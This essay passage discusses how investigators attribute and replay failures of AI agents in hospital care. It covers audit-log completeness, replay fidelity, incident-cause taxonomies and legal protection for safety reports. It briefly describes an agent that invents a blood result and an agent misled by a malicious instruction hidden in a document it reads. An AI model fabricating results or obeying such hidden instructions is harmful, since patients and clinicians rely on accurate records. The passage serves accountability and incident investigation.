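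Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame. Suppose one agent invents a blood result at step 4, and a second agent, assigned to check results, misses it at step 6. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible because it made the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until step 6. The same disagreement arises in hospitals when a pharmacist misses a doctor's mistake.

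Investigators can see the checker's part only if the log includes what the checker received. Chen and colleagues tested this with 220 failed runs. A method that found the exact step in 30% of cases with full records found it in only 17% when the records contained little more than the agents' outputs. This may be the most useful result in the field for audit trails, because hospitals can already choose to save each agent's inputs.

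Replaying an agent's run is harder than recomputing a score. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding runs could be repeated exactly. Most of the others printed values that change with each run, such as random tokens.

A replay can also be wrong even when repeating it gives the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from simulated runs in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each moment five times, and the five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched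 the original. Investigators should therefore compare a replay with the original record, since agreement among replays is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### What to collect after an agent incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a wider method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built or trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads. Cognitive errors occur while it works on the task, for example when it misreads a request.

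The blood test might have been missed because the model learned from outdated discharge guidelines, because a referral letter contained a misleading instruction, or because the agent took "repeat bloods if needed" to mean that they weren't needed. Each cause needs a different fix. Under the proposal, investigators would tell them apart using activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

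Most incident reports draw on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or its browsing history. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the organizations that use agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Their proposal is sensible, but a misreading will be the hardest cause to establish, because the agent's written reasoning may omit what shaped its answer. Investigators could reword the request, run the agent again several times, and see whether the blood test reappears.

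### Blame and learning

All these methods need honest records, and people who expect a record to be used against them have a reason to leave things out. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports the survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites. Most of those who had noticed a change called it positive, but 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 47% said their organizations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. The respondents had experience in software development, so the survey can only suggest how nurses or doctors would react.

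The survey mentions falsified records only as a possibility, so Brandes overstates this by saying that respondents described them. The closest a respondent came was describing people who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. A tamper-evident log would preserve both the changes and their reversal, but no log can record why a nurse decided not to enter information.

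Investigators who know how the night ended are more likely to blame someone, because the pending lactate then looks like an obvious warning. *ReplayRCA* found a rough parallel in one AI model. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of failed runs by 45 points when it knew they had failed, but by only 31 when it watched the same runs unfold without knowing. Three other models showed no clear difference, and the experiments did not measure hindsight in people. Investigators should still ask what a nurse with several other patients could have known at 03:45.

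**Aviation.** Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for US aviation. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Aircraft also carry flight recorders, which collect data whether or not the crew reports anything, and the reports can add what the recorders can't capture.

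A US law of 2005 gives similar protection to the reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for designated patient-safety organizations. Lawyers generally can't obtain them for a lawsuit. The law doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other original records that exist separately. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can use the underlying facts.

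An injured patient has good reasons to distrust this arrangement. She never agreed to give up evidence to make future patients safer. She usually has to prove her case, and the hospital knows far more than she does about what went wrong. If the hospital could file its audit records with a protected safety review, it could use a rule meant to encourage honesty to conceal a late lactate test or a recklessly set threshold. Courts can order disclosure in some cases, but a family that doesn't know a model was involved won't think to ask for it.

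The hospital also needs its staff to speak candidly. If every remark in a safety review could be used in court, staff would follow their lawyers' advice and say little. The family might then get every document and still not learn that the phone had rung in an empty office.

It seems fairest to treat the two kinds of evidence differently. The audit trail is a record of care, so the patient should be able to see what the model received, which threshold applied, who approved it, and what appeared on the ward's screens. The hospital should also tell her the results of the replays, including both changes that would have produced an alert. What staff say afterwards in a safety review deserves protection, except where it reveals a crime or deliberate harm. The reason a nurse types when overriding an alert belongs with the audit trail, because she writes it while caring for the patient. Some nurses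 will write less as a result. The hospital can limit this by promising not to use these entries to rate performance, and by refusing managers who ask for them for that purpose.
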